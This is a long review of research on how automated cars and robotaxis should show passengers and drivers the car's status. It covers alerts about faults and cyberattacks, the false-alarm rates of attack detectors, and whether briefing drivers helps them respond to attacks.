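Showing the path raised drivers' trust by 15.5 points, and showing the path with boxes raised it by 20.8, even though drivers gave their ratings straight after the car had tried to drive into something. A display that helps people judge a car correctly should have lowered trust at that point. Drivers may have trusted the car more because it showed them its mistake in time to correct it, which would be reasonable, or they may just have found the graphics impressive. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. Trust based on impressive graphics would be dangerous in a car that needs supervision, because people who trust automation look at it less.

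Boxes alone raised rated awareness without significantly raising trust, so on this evidence they are the safer choice for a supervising driver. The path may still be worth showing. *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield* (Jung, Labriola and Baek, 2023) tested a projected path in silent failures, and Wang and colleagues cite it as showing that the path improved drivers' takeovers. To reduce clutter, a designer who wants both graphics could show the path only when it is about to change, but neither experiment tested this.

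### Showing how certain the system is

An uncertainty display takes less effort to use because people don't have to compare it with anything. The software estimates how well it is performing, and the display shows the estimate as a symbol, a bar or a colour. But the estimate can be too high. If it is low in half of the situations in which the software fails, the display can help in at most that half. In the rest, the display shows high confidence when the driver most needs to doubt the software.

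Showing drivers the automation's uncertainty seems to work in the cases it covers. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* reports that drivers who saw an uncertainty symbol had a longer time to collision when the automation failed, meaning more seconds before impact at the current speeds. They also had better situation awareness and trusted the automation more, but the higher trust is less worrying here because they also knew more about when the automation could fail. Kunze's dissertation on communicating uncertainty likewise found that a human-like uncertainty display in the instrument cluster improved situation awareness and helped people match their trust to the system's reliability.

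People who are doing something else may never look at the instrument cluster. Seeing Machines' *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head Up Display Designs* (2026) describes a simulator experiment that put the information where drivers were already looking. The drivers watched videos while the automation drove. The designs included a bar beside the video that showed the system's uncertainty and a version that paused the video at chosen moments. Pausing is useful for a fallback-ready user, who will notice that the video has stopped even if they weren't monitoring anything, but it doesn't help someone who is watching on their own phone.

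### Continuous sound and vibration

People can hear a sound while looking elsewhere. A car can convey its reliability estimate through sonification, using a continuous tone or sound texture that changes as conditions get harder. Ponnambalam, de Zwart and Jansen, in *Sound and vision*, point out that continuous sound already helps people with other monitoring tasks, but that research on using it to supervise automated driving is limited.

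Chen, Chen and Bisantz (2023) put 40 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car that continuously signalled its reliability by sound, and tested the effect of adding visual information about each difficult situation. The visual information helped drivers take in what they saw, but it did not change whether or when they took over. Those decisions depended on the situation, such as whether a hazard was visible. The displays in the windscreen experiment also had only a weak effect on takeovers. The study did not test whether the sound itself was useful, because it only compared what was added to the sound.

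In a car that rarely fails, a continuous tone will be calm for almost the whole journey. People will stop noticing it, and anyone who likes quiet or music will turn it off if they can.

Vibration is easier to keep private and competes less with a game or a conversation. In *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) had people play the phone game Fruit Ninja in a simulated Level 4 car and gave some of them vibration patterns that stood for different road and traffic scenarios. Those who received the vibrations answered more questions about the situation correctly, looked up at the road fewer times, and seemed to play just as well. They did not find the vibrations disruptive. Pandey chose vibration alone partly so that people would be less likely to mistake it for a takeover request, which usually combines several senses.

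The drop in glances is a drawback when the car fails silently. In a real car, the vibration patterns would have to come from the car's own detection software, which would produce no vibration for a pedestrian it had missed. The person playing the game would still feel well informed and would look up less often, so they would see less of the road, the only cue that does not depend on the software. Although vibration is a good way to tell people about traffic the car is handling, it may be a poor way to help them notice hazards the car has missed.

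Feedback through the steering wheel lets drivers feel what the car is doing. Spiessl found that it helped them recognize automation errors. It only works for someone holding the wheel, so it can't help robotaxi passengers.

### What robotaxi screens show

When its driverless service was new, Waymo designed its passenger screen to reassure riders rather than to expose failures. Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview with Ryan Powell, who led user research and design at Waymo, explains how the company chose what to draw. The screen showed the planned path in green, other vehicles as flat blue rectangles, and the surrounding road and crosswalks. It showed pedestrians and cyclists as moving figures made of the points the car's lidar had measured, because riders liked to see the figures' arms and legs move.

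Waymo had also tried drawing other vehicles from lidar points. The laser reflects only off the sides facing the car, so the vehicles looked half finished. The designers worried that riders would take this for an error and doubt the technology, so they replaced the points with rectangles. This was sensible, because half-drawn vehicles were normal and would have caused false alarms on every ride. But a rectangle looks equally solid whether the sensors have a good or poor view of the vehicle, so the change also removed a hint about the quality of the data.

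The messages on the screen are more useful to a passenger than the drawing because they give a reason for what the car is doing, which an untrained person can check by looking outside. Waymo (2019) gives the example of a car that stops for longer than usual. Riders look first at the screen, which shows the message "yielding to pedestrians" and where those pedestrians are. A passenger who reads this but sees an empty crossing has a reason to call the operator.

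More recent screens make it easier for passengers to ignore the driving. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes the cabin of its new Ojai vehicle, which has three screens and an interface for a "lean-back" ride. A single passenger gets full controls on the nearest screen, while the other two may show a simplified trip view or a media player. A setting called Calm Mode dims the screen and leaves very little trip information. Passengers can also ask questions of a voice assistant based on Google's Gemini, or ask it to have the car pull over. The assistant has no access to real-time driving data, so if a passenger asks why the car has stopped in a live lane, it cannot base its answer on what the car is doing.

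Other companies' published descriptions of their displays mostly cover trip information. According to a Zoox brochure (2025), the touchscreen in the Amazon subsidiary's robotaxi shows the arrival time, location and route, and controls the music. Teslarati's *Tesla is pushing Robotaxi features to owner cars with Spring Update* (2026) reports that Tesla has brought the interactive rear-seat map from its Robotaxi to customers' cars. A map can help passengers notice a wrong destination or an unannounced detour, but it can't show them that the car has failed to detect a pedestrian.

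One small feature of Tesla's screen is closer to a health display. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* explains that a green indicator appears in the menu bar of the rear touchscreen whenever the cabin camera is active. The indicator is there for privacy, but it shows passengers a state they could not otherwise perceive. A vehicle should also show passengers the state of its link to the operator.

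### What survives in the back seat

A windscreen display loses much of its benefit for passengers in the back, who have only a partial view of the road to compare with the drawing. The seating can narrow that view further. *Amazon's ride-hailing exec wants to 'move people around' in robotaxis* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Zoox's co-founder praised its face-to-face seating as more social, but passengers who ride backwards see only the road behind the car.

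Even on generous guesses, a passenger is unlikely to notice that the screen has left out a pedestrian. If a passenger looks up a fifth of the time, can see the pedestrian half of the time, and would notice the missing figure on the screen half of the time, the chance of catching the error is 5%. Designers should not count the drawn scene as protection against missed pedestrians, even if passengers enjoy it.

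A live picture from the front camera, with boxes drawn around the objects the car detects, would again let passengers compare the scene with what the car has detected, even without a view of the road. They could see that the woman has no box. This works only if the picture bypasses the detection software and somebody is watching the screen. It may be worth offering to nervous passengers who want to check the car, but not as a safety measure.

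The information that survives best is about slow problems, where a passenger has time to look and something to do. Four items would cover most of them:

- The destination in the passenger's own words, as first entered, next to the address to which the car is now driving.
- The next turn and the reason for any stop.
- The time since the car last exchanged data with the operator.
- Whether a call to support would connect now.

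For the third item, a count of the seconds since the last contact works better than a status label, which can go stale, as the "Active" trip on the app in Wuhan did. The screen has to do the counting itself, so that the number keeps climbing when the link drops. If the whole screen freezes, the number stops, and a passenger can see this even when the vehicle is stopped at a red light.

Short gaps in the mobile signal are common and harmless, so the count should stay small and grey until a gap lasts longer than usual for that route. It should also stay visible when a passenger dims the screen or starts a film, because otherwise the most relaxed passengers will be the last to learn that nobody outside the car can hear them.

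## Designing the alert

People can ignore a display that runs for the whole ride, but an alert interrupts them. The vehicle or its operator should therefore give an alert only if it benefits the people inside.

An alert nearly always helps a supervising driver or fallback-ready user, because they may have to drive. A passenger has fewer reasons to want an interruption. An alert is useful if the passenger can do something to help, such as fasten a seat belt, or if the car may be about to do something odd, since an unexplained stop could frighten someone into getting out. It is also useful if the passenger is relying on something that no longer works, such as the help button, or may be about to type card details into a screen that an intruder controls. Otherwise, the operator can deal with the fault without alerting the passenger.

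| What the vehicle has detected | What to tell a passenger | When |
|---|---|---|
| One of two duplicate sensors has failed, and the car drives as before | Nothing during the ride; an entry in the trip record | Afterwards |
| The link to the operator has dropped for longer than usual | A quiet notice | As soon as a call for help would fail |
| The car has to stop | A spoken alert | Before it starts to slow down |
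| An intruder may have copied trip data | A written explanation | After the ride, or at once if the passenger is about to enter more |
| An intruder may have altered the driving software | The same spoken alert as for any other stop | Before the car slows down, with the cause to follow once someone knows it |

Passengers arguably have a right to know about every fault, and they can find each one in the trip record. Alerting them to every fault would teach them that alerts are usually unimportant.

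### Forty-five people and six announced attacks

*Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks* (Ban and Jeon, 2025) measured how busy people respond to an alert. The 45 participants, aged 20 to 35, sat at the wheel of a simulated Level 4 car travelling at 55 mph. Fifteen had no task and fifteen typed on a laptop on their knees. The other fifteen typed while playing a spoken word game, in which each word had to begin with the last letter of the one before.

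After about two minutes, the car beeped for two seconds and a message of around 25 words appeared on a tablet in the centre console. Participants had 30 seconds to press a pedal. Each participant did this six times, with a different message each time. Three messages concerned minor matters: an unfamiliar driver's name and phone, old text messages going out again, and a 45-minute delay. The other three concerned problems that seemed to affect safety: a false speed reading, a changed destination and a frozen screen. The car drove normally throughout.

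On two of the six runs, the researchers also paused the simulation without warning and asked about the road, to measure situation awareness.

| | No task | Typing | Typing and word game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness, out of 100 | 84 | 29 | 30 |
| Average time to press the pedal | 3.79 s | 4.57 s | 4.62 s |
| Distance covered in that time at 55 mph | 93 m | 112 m | 114 m |

All the participants responded, and the busiest group needed only about 20 metres more than the group with nothing to do. But typing cut awareness of the road by about two thirds. An alert can therefore get someone to put a foot on a pedal quickly while they have little idea what is around the car. That may be good enough for a passenger who only has to press a button, but it is dangerous for a fallback-ready user, who could start steering before looking.

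Pressing the pedal is also weak evidence that people understood the message. Reading 25 words takes about six seconds at an ordinary speed of four words a second, so many participants probably responded to the beep before they had finished reading. This would explain why they did not respond significantly faster to the messages about safety. Because the car alerted participants to every attack, the experiment measured how people respond to an alert, not whether they would have noticed a changed destination by themselves.

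The difference in response times is less certain than the paper suggests. The 45 participants each responded six times, and someone who is slow once is likely to be slow again, but the paper's test appears to treat all 270 trials as independent. When recalculated from the published averages and spreads, the difference is significant only if the correlation between two responses by the same person is below about 0.2. That correlation was about 0.35 in the steering experiment by Mole and colleagues, and if it were as high here, the difference could be due to chance. The awareness test does not have this problem, and the gap it found is very large.

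### How early to give the alert

A vehicle can sometimes predict a few seconds ahead that its automation will fail, for example as fog thickens. In *Countermeasures to Detect and Combat Inattention While Driving Partially Automated Systems*, Rodriguez Paras and Ferris (2023) tested whether giving drivers a cue at that point helps. In a simulator, 24 people aged 18 to 78 supervised a partly automated car for about 20 minutes while playing a puzzle game on a tablet and counting chickens by the roadside. Automatic control of the steering, the pedals or both failed six times. Drivers got a cue two to three seconds before four of these failures.

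Each driver received one kind of cue, either a red light, a beep or a vibration on the arms and legs. For half of the drivers, the cue only signalled that something was about to fail. For the others, its location also showed what needed attention. For example, a vibration at the wrists meant the steering, and one at the ankles meant the pedals.

Drivers took over in under 5 seconds when they had received a cue, and in 15 to 20 seconds when they had not. These times were measured from the failure, so the cue gave drivers a head start of two or three seconds, but that is too short to explain a gap of ten seconds or more. Differences between the events may explain part of the gap. The same two failures came without a cue for every driver, one with boxes lying on the road and the other on a curve, and drivers may have found those two harder to recognise or less urgent. A fairer test would have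 given half of the drivers a cue for each event.

The experiment found no significant difference between light, sound and vibration, or between the simple and the more specific cues. With about four people for each version, it could have detected only very large differences, so the choice of cue may still matter.

An alert also has to come early enough for slow people, who can take far longer than average to respond. According to *Information Presentation in Takeover Requests* (2021), manufacturers have reported average takeover times of 0.84 to 3.06 seconds but maximum times of up to 21 seconds, and they have no standard way of measuring either. At 110 km/h, a car covers 94 metres in 3.06 seconds and about 640 metres in 21. Some drivers will miss any practical deadline, so Australia's 2021 draft rule, as iMOVE (2023) describes it, required the vehicle to begin a minimum risk manoeuvre if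 nobody had taken over within 10 seconds.

Spoken alerts for passengers are limited by how long they take to say. A clear voice speaks about 2.5 words a second, so a 25-word message takes ten seconds. A car braking gently from 50 km/h, at 1.5 m/s², stops in about nine seconds. If the voice starts when the braking does, the car will stop before the passenger has heard whether to stay inside. The voice should therefore start before the car slows down. In an emergency stop there is no time for words, so the best option is a sharp tone, followed by an explanation once the car has stopped.

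### Sound, text and vibration

A written alert reaches only someone who looks at it. The US road safety agency NHTSA compared ways of asking the user of a Level 3 car to take over, and found that the most effective ones included a non-visual signal. Eye-tracking results from Ban and Jeon suggest why. The group with two tasks most needed the alert, but after it appeared they spent a smaller share of the time looking at the tablet that displayed it than either of the other groups, and stayed longest on the laptop.

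Sound alone isn't enough either, because some passengers are deaf, some don't speak the language, and many wear headphones, which the car can't mute. Text stays on the screen for anyone who missed the beginning, and passengers can choose its language when they book. A vibrating seat can get the attention of someone who can't hear the voice, but it can't explain anything. A sensible default is a short tone, a spoken message and the same words on the screen, with seat vibration for passengers who ask for it. For a driver, the text should be very short, because reading it takes the driver's eyes off the road, as the ransom message showed.

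Passengers seem to like alerts that combine sound and pictures. Bolzmacher, Panëels and colleagues, in *Safety and security perception in shared autonomous shuttles*, surveyed 66 people and then gave 12 others a ride in a shuttle on a Spanish test track. During the ride, the screen and speakers announced a degraded mode, an emergency brake and an evacuation. Both groups preferred brief messages that used both sound and pictures. In the survey, 58 of the 66 wanted the remote operator's phone number on the display. The 12 riders all worked for an organisation involved in the research, so they were probably calmer and better informed than the public.

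After their experiment, Ban and Jeon asked participants what kinds of alert they wanted. Thirteen wanted speech that explained the situation and suggested what to do. Thirteen preferred text, with bold type, pop-ups and colours to show how serious the attack was, and six wanted the alert on the windscreen. Nine wanted speech for dangers and text for everything else. Three suggested a "High alert mode" with frequent updates, while one preferred to hear only about critical problems.

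The interest in speech may come partly from the question, which gave as its example a voice that explains the situation and offers guidance. Still, keeping the voice for dangers is a good idea, since passengers who hear it only when something serious has happened have more reason to listen. Letting people adjust the minor notices is harmless, but nobody should be able to switch off the alert for a stop.

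### Why most attack alerts would be false

All the cues that Rodriguez Paras and Ferris gave were correct, so drivers didn't have to decide whether to believe them. Because real attacks are rare, some alerts about them would be false alarms.

As an invented example, suppose that attackers hit one trip in 100,000, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal trips. In 10 million trips, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in a hundred would be real.

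The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = *pD* / [*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

where *p* is the chance of an attack on a trip, *D* the share of attacks that the detector catches, and *F* the share of normal trips with a false alarm. Making the detector catch every attack hardly changes the answer. Reducing false alarms does, but for half of the alerts to be real, *F* would have to fall to about one trip in 100,000, which is a hundred times lower.

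A second check is often easier to arrange than such an accurate detector. Suppose the operator's staff compare the car's behaviour with other records before anyone alerts the passenger, and they confirm 99% of the real attacks but only 1% of the false alarms. That leaves 98 real alerts and 100 false ones, so about half are real. The check works this well only if its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, which they won't be if both depend on the same faulty sensor.

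With the first set of figures, somebody who takes 500 trips a year would get a false alert about once every two years and a real one about once in 200 years, which is too rare for alerts to become routine. If the operator runs 100,000 trips a day, its staff will see about a hundred false alerts and one real one every day, so they are the people most likely to start dismissing them. Unlike a passenger, though, they can see the whole fleet. Twenty alerts in the same minute probably share a cause, although that cause could as easily be a bad software update as an attack.

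A false alert can harm passengers through what it leads them to do. If there are a hundred false alerts for every real one, an instruction is worth giving only if it helps people in a real attack at least a hundred times as much as it hurts them in a false alarm. Telling passengers to keep their seat belts on meets this test because it does no harm. Telling them to get out immediately on a motorway does not, unless the evidence is far stronger than a single detector can supply. The car can act on weaker evidence by pulling over to check, which delays passengers by only a few minutes if it stops somewhere safe.

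### "Attack" or "fault"

By the same arithmetic, if the car pulls over after every alert and tells passengers it is under attack, it will be wrong about 10,000 times out of 10,100. Telling them instead that a safety check has failed will always be accurate.

People don't seem to be asking for alerts that use the word "attack" either. Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, showed each of 100 American car owners one of two short videos of a simulated automated car. In one, a dirty-looking patch that an attacker had put on the road made the car swerve into a lorry. In the other, the car failed to recognise an altered stop sign and overshot it. On average, participants did not believe either event was an attack, and several took the patch for ice.

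The researchers also asked what information would help a driver take over safely. Of the 43 people who had seen the crash, 34 wanted an alert, 20 wanted the reasons for the car's decisions, and 11 wanted a request to take over. Of the 57 who had seen the stop sign, 25 did not seem to understand why anyone would need to take over. So people mainly wanted to know what the car could not do and what was expected of them. Some of the information people wanted is impossible to provide. For example, one participant wanted a warning that the car was about to swerve, but a car that had detected the error could have stayed in its lane.

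Explanations may also help with some attacks more than others. Li, Gao and colleagues, in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, tested them in a simulated Level 3 car, varying the type of attack, whether drivers received an explanation, and how reliable the automation was. In their preliminary results, the benefit of explanations appeared to depend on the type of attack. This may be because an explanation is most useful when it points to something the driver can see and check, such as a damaged sign. The results don't establish this, but they are a reason to test each explanation separately.

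One argument for saying "attack" in the alert is that a passenger who hears only about a fault will go on trusting the screen, and may type in a password or pay a ransom. Another is that calling it a fault when the operator knows it was an attack is a lie, and people are likely to find out.

In the first experiment by Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 163 people in the UK watched an animated ride in which the dashboard began to flash and beep, and then learned that this was a cyberattack. Average trust in the vehicle fell from about 80 out of 100 before the ride to 34 at the end. It ended at about 44 among people who read that the company had responded well, and at 25 among those who read that it had responded badly. The good response included telling customers promptly, but also containing the incident, reporting it to the authorities and paying compensation, so the experiment can't show how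 much the prompt notice contributed. It also can't show whether the word "attack" reduced trust more than "fault" would have, because everyone was told that it was an attack.

It is best to avoid the word "cyber" in any case. Participants in that experiment ranked it last among ten desirable features of a car, but it rose to fifth among new participants who were given a definition.

On balance, an alert during the ride should describe what has stopped working, and mention tampering only if the evidence is good and it changes what the passenger should do. The operator can explain the cause afterwards, once it is known. None of these experiments compared the two words for the same event, so this advice rests on the arithmetic and on common sense. A simple test would put two groups through the same stop with different wording and count how many people in each try to get out.

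### Sample messages

Ban and Jeon give this example of a spoken alert: "Unauthorized GPS spoofing detected. Your vehicle location may be inaccurate. Reconfirm your route." It is short and includes an action for passengers to take. But most passengers won't know what GPS spoofing is, and the message leaves out what the car is doing about it. Passengers would also have to reconfirm the route, presumably on a map that may be wrong.

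The messages below are for passengers in a driverless car. Each covers what happened, what the car is doing and what the passenger should do.

| Situation | What happened | What the car is doing | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | "This car has lost contact with our support team." | "It can drive without them and is still going to Station Road." | "Keep your belt on. In an emergency, call 112 on your own phone." |
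| Controlled stop | "A sensor has failed." | "The car is pulling over." | "Stay inside with your belt on, unless you see smoke or fire." |
| Suspected intrusion | "A safety check has failed, and someone may have tampered with this car." | "It is pulling over." | "Stay inside with your belt on, unless you see smoke or fire. Don't pay or type anything on the screen." |

The message for a controlled stop has 21 words and takes about eight seconds to say. The message for a suspected intrusion takes about 15 seconds, so it has to start well before the car slows down. It is meant only for cases where a second check also points to an intrusion. Until then, the car can pull over and say only the first five words, "A safety check has failed", without mentioning tampering.

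The vehicle should play "The car is pulling over" only once it has confirmed that the manoeuvre has begun, because an intruder or a fault may have affected the software that carries out the stop. Telling passengers to stay inside makes sense only if the car stops somewhere safer than the road around it. If it stops in a live lane or on a railway crossing, passengers need different advice, which the operator also has to prepare.

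A fallback-ready user needs the action first, because there may be no time for the rest. An alert could be worded, "Take the wheel now. The car can't see the lane." The first four words take less than two seconds to say. Designers can't assume the user has encountered such an alert before, and untrained drivers sometimes ignore or misread warnings.

Passengers need updates once the car has stopped. A message every two or three minutes would have served passengers in Wuhan better than a wrong estimate or half an hour of silence, even if the operator could say only that it knew about the car and didn't yet know when help would arrive. The operator should estimate an arrival time only if someone has set out.

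### Forged and blocked alerts

All six messages in the experiment by Ban and Jeon appeared on the centre tablet, including the one about the tablet freezing. This works in a laboratory, but a screen that has really frozen can't display a new alert. An intruder who controls the screen could also remove a true alert or display a false one. Kang and Kim, in *Threat Analysis and Detection in In-Vehicle Infotainment System*, note that infotainment systems are becoming more exposed as vehicles connect to outside networks.

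A forged alert might demand money, tell passengers that a problem has gone away, or order them to leave the car. The order to leave is the most dangerous because obeying it on a fast road could kill someone. The car should therefore never rely on the main screen alone to tell passengers to get out.

An alert with a familiar label can be fake. Ferriès, Payre and colleagues (2025), in *What if passengers experienced cyberattacks*, asked 420 people to rate how safe they would feel during various attacks on a driverless shuttle. Ratings were highest when the alert came from the vehicle's own antivirus software. But criminals have long used fake antivirus warnings to deceive people at home computers. They could copy this alert too, and the passengers most reassured by the label would be the easiest to fool.

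A better protection is a second channel that the main screen can't control. It could be a small unit above the door with its own processor, battery, speaker and lamp, able to play only a handful of recorded messages. Limiting what the unit can do makes it easier to secure and check. Passengers would need only one rule, to follow the unit's lamp and voice if the screen shows something different. The unit needs a lamp as well as a voice because an intruder might play a similar voice through the car's main speakers. The intruder might also draw a lamp on the screen, but could not light the real one without also breaking into the unit.

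Blocked alerts are harder to deal with, because passengers can't notice a message that never arrives. The unit can help if the driving computer sends it a signal every second. If the signal stops for several seconds, the unit plays its own recording: "The car's main computer is not responding. Stay inside with your belt on." This works when the computer has crashed or lost contact with the unit, but not when an intruder keeps the signal going while changing what the car does. To detect that, the unit would need its own data, such as motion sensor readings to compare with the speed the driving computer reports, and each such comparison adds another source of false alarms.

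The protected unit can also break, and passengers may not trust a small lamp over a large, bright screen. Anyone in doubt should be able to call the operator through the app on their own phone, if it has a signal. The agent who answers must be able to see which alerts the operator's systems and the car's protected unit have issued. The passenger in Wuhan got two conflicting explanations, and an agent with that record could at least have told them whether the message on the screen was real.

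## Deciding how to brief or train people beforehand

When a failure triggers no alert, or an attacker forges or blocks the alert, people have to rely on what they already know. Briefing or training could help them look in the right place, recognise a fault or attack, or respond well. It can improve one of these without improving the others, and researchers have mostly measured how well people respond.

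### Fifty drivers and a dead dashboard

The clearest evidence comes from a study on real roads, *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack* (Lanigan, 2025). Fifty people aged 19 to 69 drove a truck, similar to those rented for moving house, around a 20-mile route in Colorado. About halfway, on a quiet road with a 40 mph limit and room to pull over, a researcher in the passenger seat secretly triggered an attack on the instrument panel. The speedometer and rev counter dropped to zero, all the warning lights came on, and a beep sounded twice a second. The steering and brakes still worked normally. The attack ended after 60 seconds, or soon after the driver stopped.

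One group was told nothing about attacks. A second was told that an attack was possible and to respond as they normally would. A third received the same warning and a three-step protocol: check surroundings, slow down, and pull over. Nineteen of the drivers were professionals, such as firefighters and commercial drivers, who regularly drive or train in heavy vehicles.

| What drivers knew beforehand | Ordinary drivers who stopped | Professionals who stopped | Distance driven during the attack (ordinary / professional) | Average reaction time |
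|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 11 | 5 of 6 | 828 m / 520 m | 30.3 s |
| An attack was possible | 3 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 674 m / 312 m | 16.1 s |
| An attack was possible, and what to do | 10 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 224 m / 254 m | 7.5 s |

Among ordinary drivers, one stopped without knowing about the threat, and three stopped when they knew about it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. When drivers were also given the three steps, all ten stopped, an increase that chance would produce only about three times in a thousand. *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, the journal version of the study, concludes that awareness alone is not enough, and the stopping results support this.

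The other measures are harder to interpret. Reaction time was measured until the driver fully released the accelerator, and the difference between the two warned groups was not statistically significant. Ten of the eleven ordinary drivers in the uninformed group never stopped, so their 828 metres is mostly how far they drove before the attack ended automatically, although the journal version describes the distances as stopping distances.

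Some drivers in the third group may have stopped out of obedience, because they had just received instructions and were sitting next to a researcher. Lanigan also filled the uninformed group first and randomly assigned drivers only between the two warned groups. The attack was deliberately hard to miss, so the study measured how people respond to an obvious problem rather than whether they notice a subtle one.

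Five of the six professionals stopped without having heard anything about cyberattacks. They presumably knew what to do when a truck's instruments fail, whatever the cause. Six people are too few to be sure, but the result suggests drivers can respond well without recognising an attack.

### Ten minutes of slides

Two papers on training also cover the 32 young drivers who encountered the false siren, the dashboard warnings and the weaving car in Zhang and colleagues' simulator experiment. Parker, Zhang and colleagues (2022) coded the drivers' actions from video in *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024) analysed their speed, braking and mirror checks in *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*. Because both papers describe the same people, neither can independently confirm the other.

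Eight drivers received training, eight received warnings in the car, eight received both and eight received neither. The training took 10 to 15 minutes and consisted of 12 slides on real incidents, why cars are vulnerable, what an attack might do and how to respond. Drivers then answered questions about five scenes, such as what they would do if the car changed lanes by itself, and the experimenter corrected any wrong answers. The approach is called 3M, for mistake, mitigation and mastery.

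Trained drivers were much more likely to pull over. In Parker and colleagues' model, the odds of pulling over were about 6.6 times as high for drivers with only training as for drivers with neither training nor warnings, and about 52 times as high for drivers with both. If 20% of drivers with neither had pulled over, these odds would correspond to 62% of drivers with only training and 93% of drivers with both. Drivers who received only warnings looked at them but were not significantly more likely to pull over than drivers with neither.

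These odds are uncertain because the analysis appears to treat each person's three drives as independent. With a rough correction for this, the effect of training alone would no longer be statistically significant if the correlation between one person's responses exceeded about 0.55. A correlation that high is plausible, since someone who pulls over once may well do so every time.

Wang and colleagues report average speeds before and after each event, which give these reductions:

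| Event | No training | Training | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False siren | 7.6 mph | 12.9 mph | 8.9 mph | 10.7 mph |
| Dashboard warnings | 0.9 mph | 6.3 mph | 3.6 mph | 3.4 mph |
| Weaving between lanes | 9.8 mph | 14.7 mph | 9.4 mph | 15.4 mph |

Of these differences, only the effect of training after the dashboard warnings and the effect of the in-car warning during the weaving were statistically significant. The warning for the weaving told drivers to slow down and prepare to pull over, while the warnings for the other two events said only that drivers' comfort and convenience might suffer. As in the truck, people seem to have responded best to being told what to do, though they may also have responded more to the weaving because it is more frightening than a dashboard light. If an alert can give the instruction when people need it, they do not have to remember it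 from training.

A stronger reaction is not always better. Wang and colleagues count more time braking harder than 0.45 g as an improvement, but a driver who brakes that hard because of a check-engine light could be rear-ended. Pulling over for a siren is sensible even if no ambulance is coming. Some drivers pulled over, drove on when the siren stopped, and pulled over again when it restarted, much as they would for a real emergency vehicle.

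### Looking in the right place

Trained drivers in the slide experiment seemed to look around less. After the siren, they averaged a combined 4.6 mirror checks and changes in the number of hands on the wheel, compared with 8.3 for untrained drivers. During the weaving, the averages were 1.8 and 5.2. Wang and colleagues think training led drivers to slow down immediately without checking their surroundings. Trained drivers may also have had less time to look, because pulling over usually ended the drive.

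*Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* (Petkac, 2026), a master's thesis from Old Dominion University, compared 3M training with a placebo programme in a driving simulator. A placebo is a fairer comparison than no training, because any lesson might make people more alert. Drivers given 3M training looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily. This does not necessarily contradict the slide experiment, since drivers can look more often at relevant information and less often in the mirrors.

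Training could help people notice silent failures if it teaches them where to look for signs of them, which general facts about hackers would not do. For example, a supervising driver needs to know that if the display shows no box around a pedestrian, the car may not brake.

### Recognising an attack

It is much less clear whether training helps people recognise an attack. Wang and colleagues say they assessed only drivers' behaviour, not their knowledge of vehicle cybersecurity or their understanding of what was happening. A trained driver who pulled over may have recognised an attack or just followed the instructions in the training slides.

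Aliebrahimi surveyed the 20 supervising drivers after their four simulated drives to examine what they already knew. Those who knew terms such as "spoofing" (passing off false data as genuine) scored higher on situation awareness in some of the drives. The car was at Level 2, although *Take the wheel or let the car drive autonomously?*, a Colorado State University news story about the research, says that participants drove in "autonomous mode".

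The link between knowledge and awareness is weak evidence for teaching people about cybersecurity. Seven of the 28 comparisons listed in the thesis were significant, while chance alone would produce one or two. One of the seven contains an error, because its F value of 1.2 would give a p-value of about 0.36, not the reported 0.01. Three of the four questions behind each awareness score were about ordinary details, such as the colour of the car behind. People who know cybersecurity terms may simply be more observant, or better at this sort of quiz.

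Participants stopped on only 32 of the 72 drives on which they identified the unusual event. Aliebrahimi concludes that most drivers did not know how to respond, and adds in the university's story that some people may not even know that hackers can attack a car. A briefing can tell them this, but that knowledge did little for ordinary drivers in the truck until they also knew what to do.

### How long the lesson lasts

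No published study appears to have tested whether such training still works weeks later. The drivers in the slide experiment went straight from the lesson to the attacks, and Wang and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects last. The truck drivers received their briefing for that same trip. A vehicle owner might go years between a lesson and the first serious fault, without the practice that simulator participants get from repeated failures.

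Designers should therefore ask people to remember very little. People are more likely to remember a single rule that covers many faults, such as slowing down and pulling over when the instruments stop making sense, than a list of attacks. The car could also repeat the lesson while it is parked, for example after a software update that changes what the automation can do.

### Whether expecting an attack causes false alarms

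People who expect attacks may start to see them where there are none. Lanigan gives the hypothetical example of a primed driver who blames an attacker for a check-engine light when the vehicle is only overdue for maintenance. Neither the truck study nor the slide experiment could measure this, because every drive after a briefing included a staged attack. To measure it, a study would also need to give briefed people uneventful rides and rides with harmless oddities.

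Signal detection theory suggests that a briefing could lead people to report more harmless oddities as well as more real failures. Suppose a person can separate the two with a sensitivity of d′ = 1.81 and is reluctant to report anything (c = 1.5). They would report 28% of real failures and 0.8% of harmless oddities. If a briefing leads them to believe failures are ten times as common, their best criterion falls by ln(10)/1.81, or about 1.27. They would then report 75% of real failures and 13% of harmless oddities, although they would be no better at telling them apart.

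If an operator runs 100,000 trips a day and 5% of them include a harmless but puzzling stop, false reports would rise from about 40 a day to about 640. The operator may be able to handle these calls, and might accept them in return for hearing about more real failures. It would be much worse if the same briefing made hundreds of people a day get out of their cars. A briefing should therefore make it easy to ask for help, but not encourage people to leave the car.

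### Owners and professional drivers

Training is practical for people who will use the same vehicle many times. Employers can require professional drivers to take a course, practise on staged failures and return for a refresher. Owners are harder to reach, but they can learn from a dealer or from the car itself before they first use the automation.

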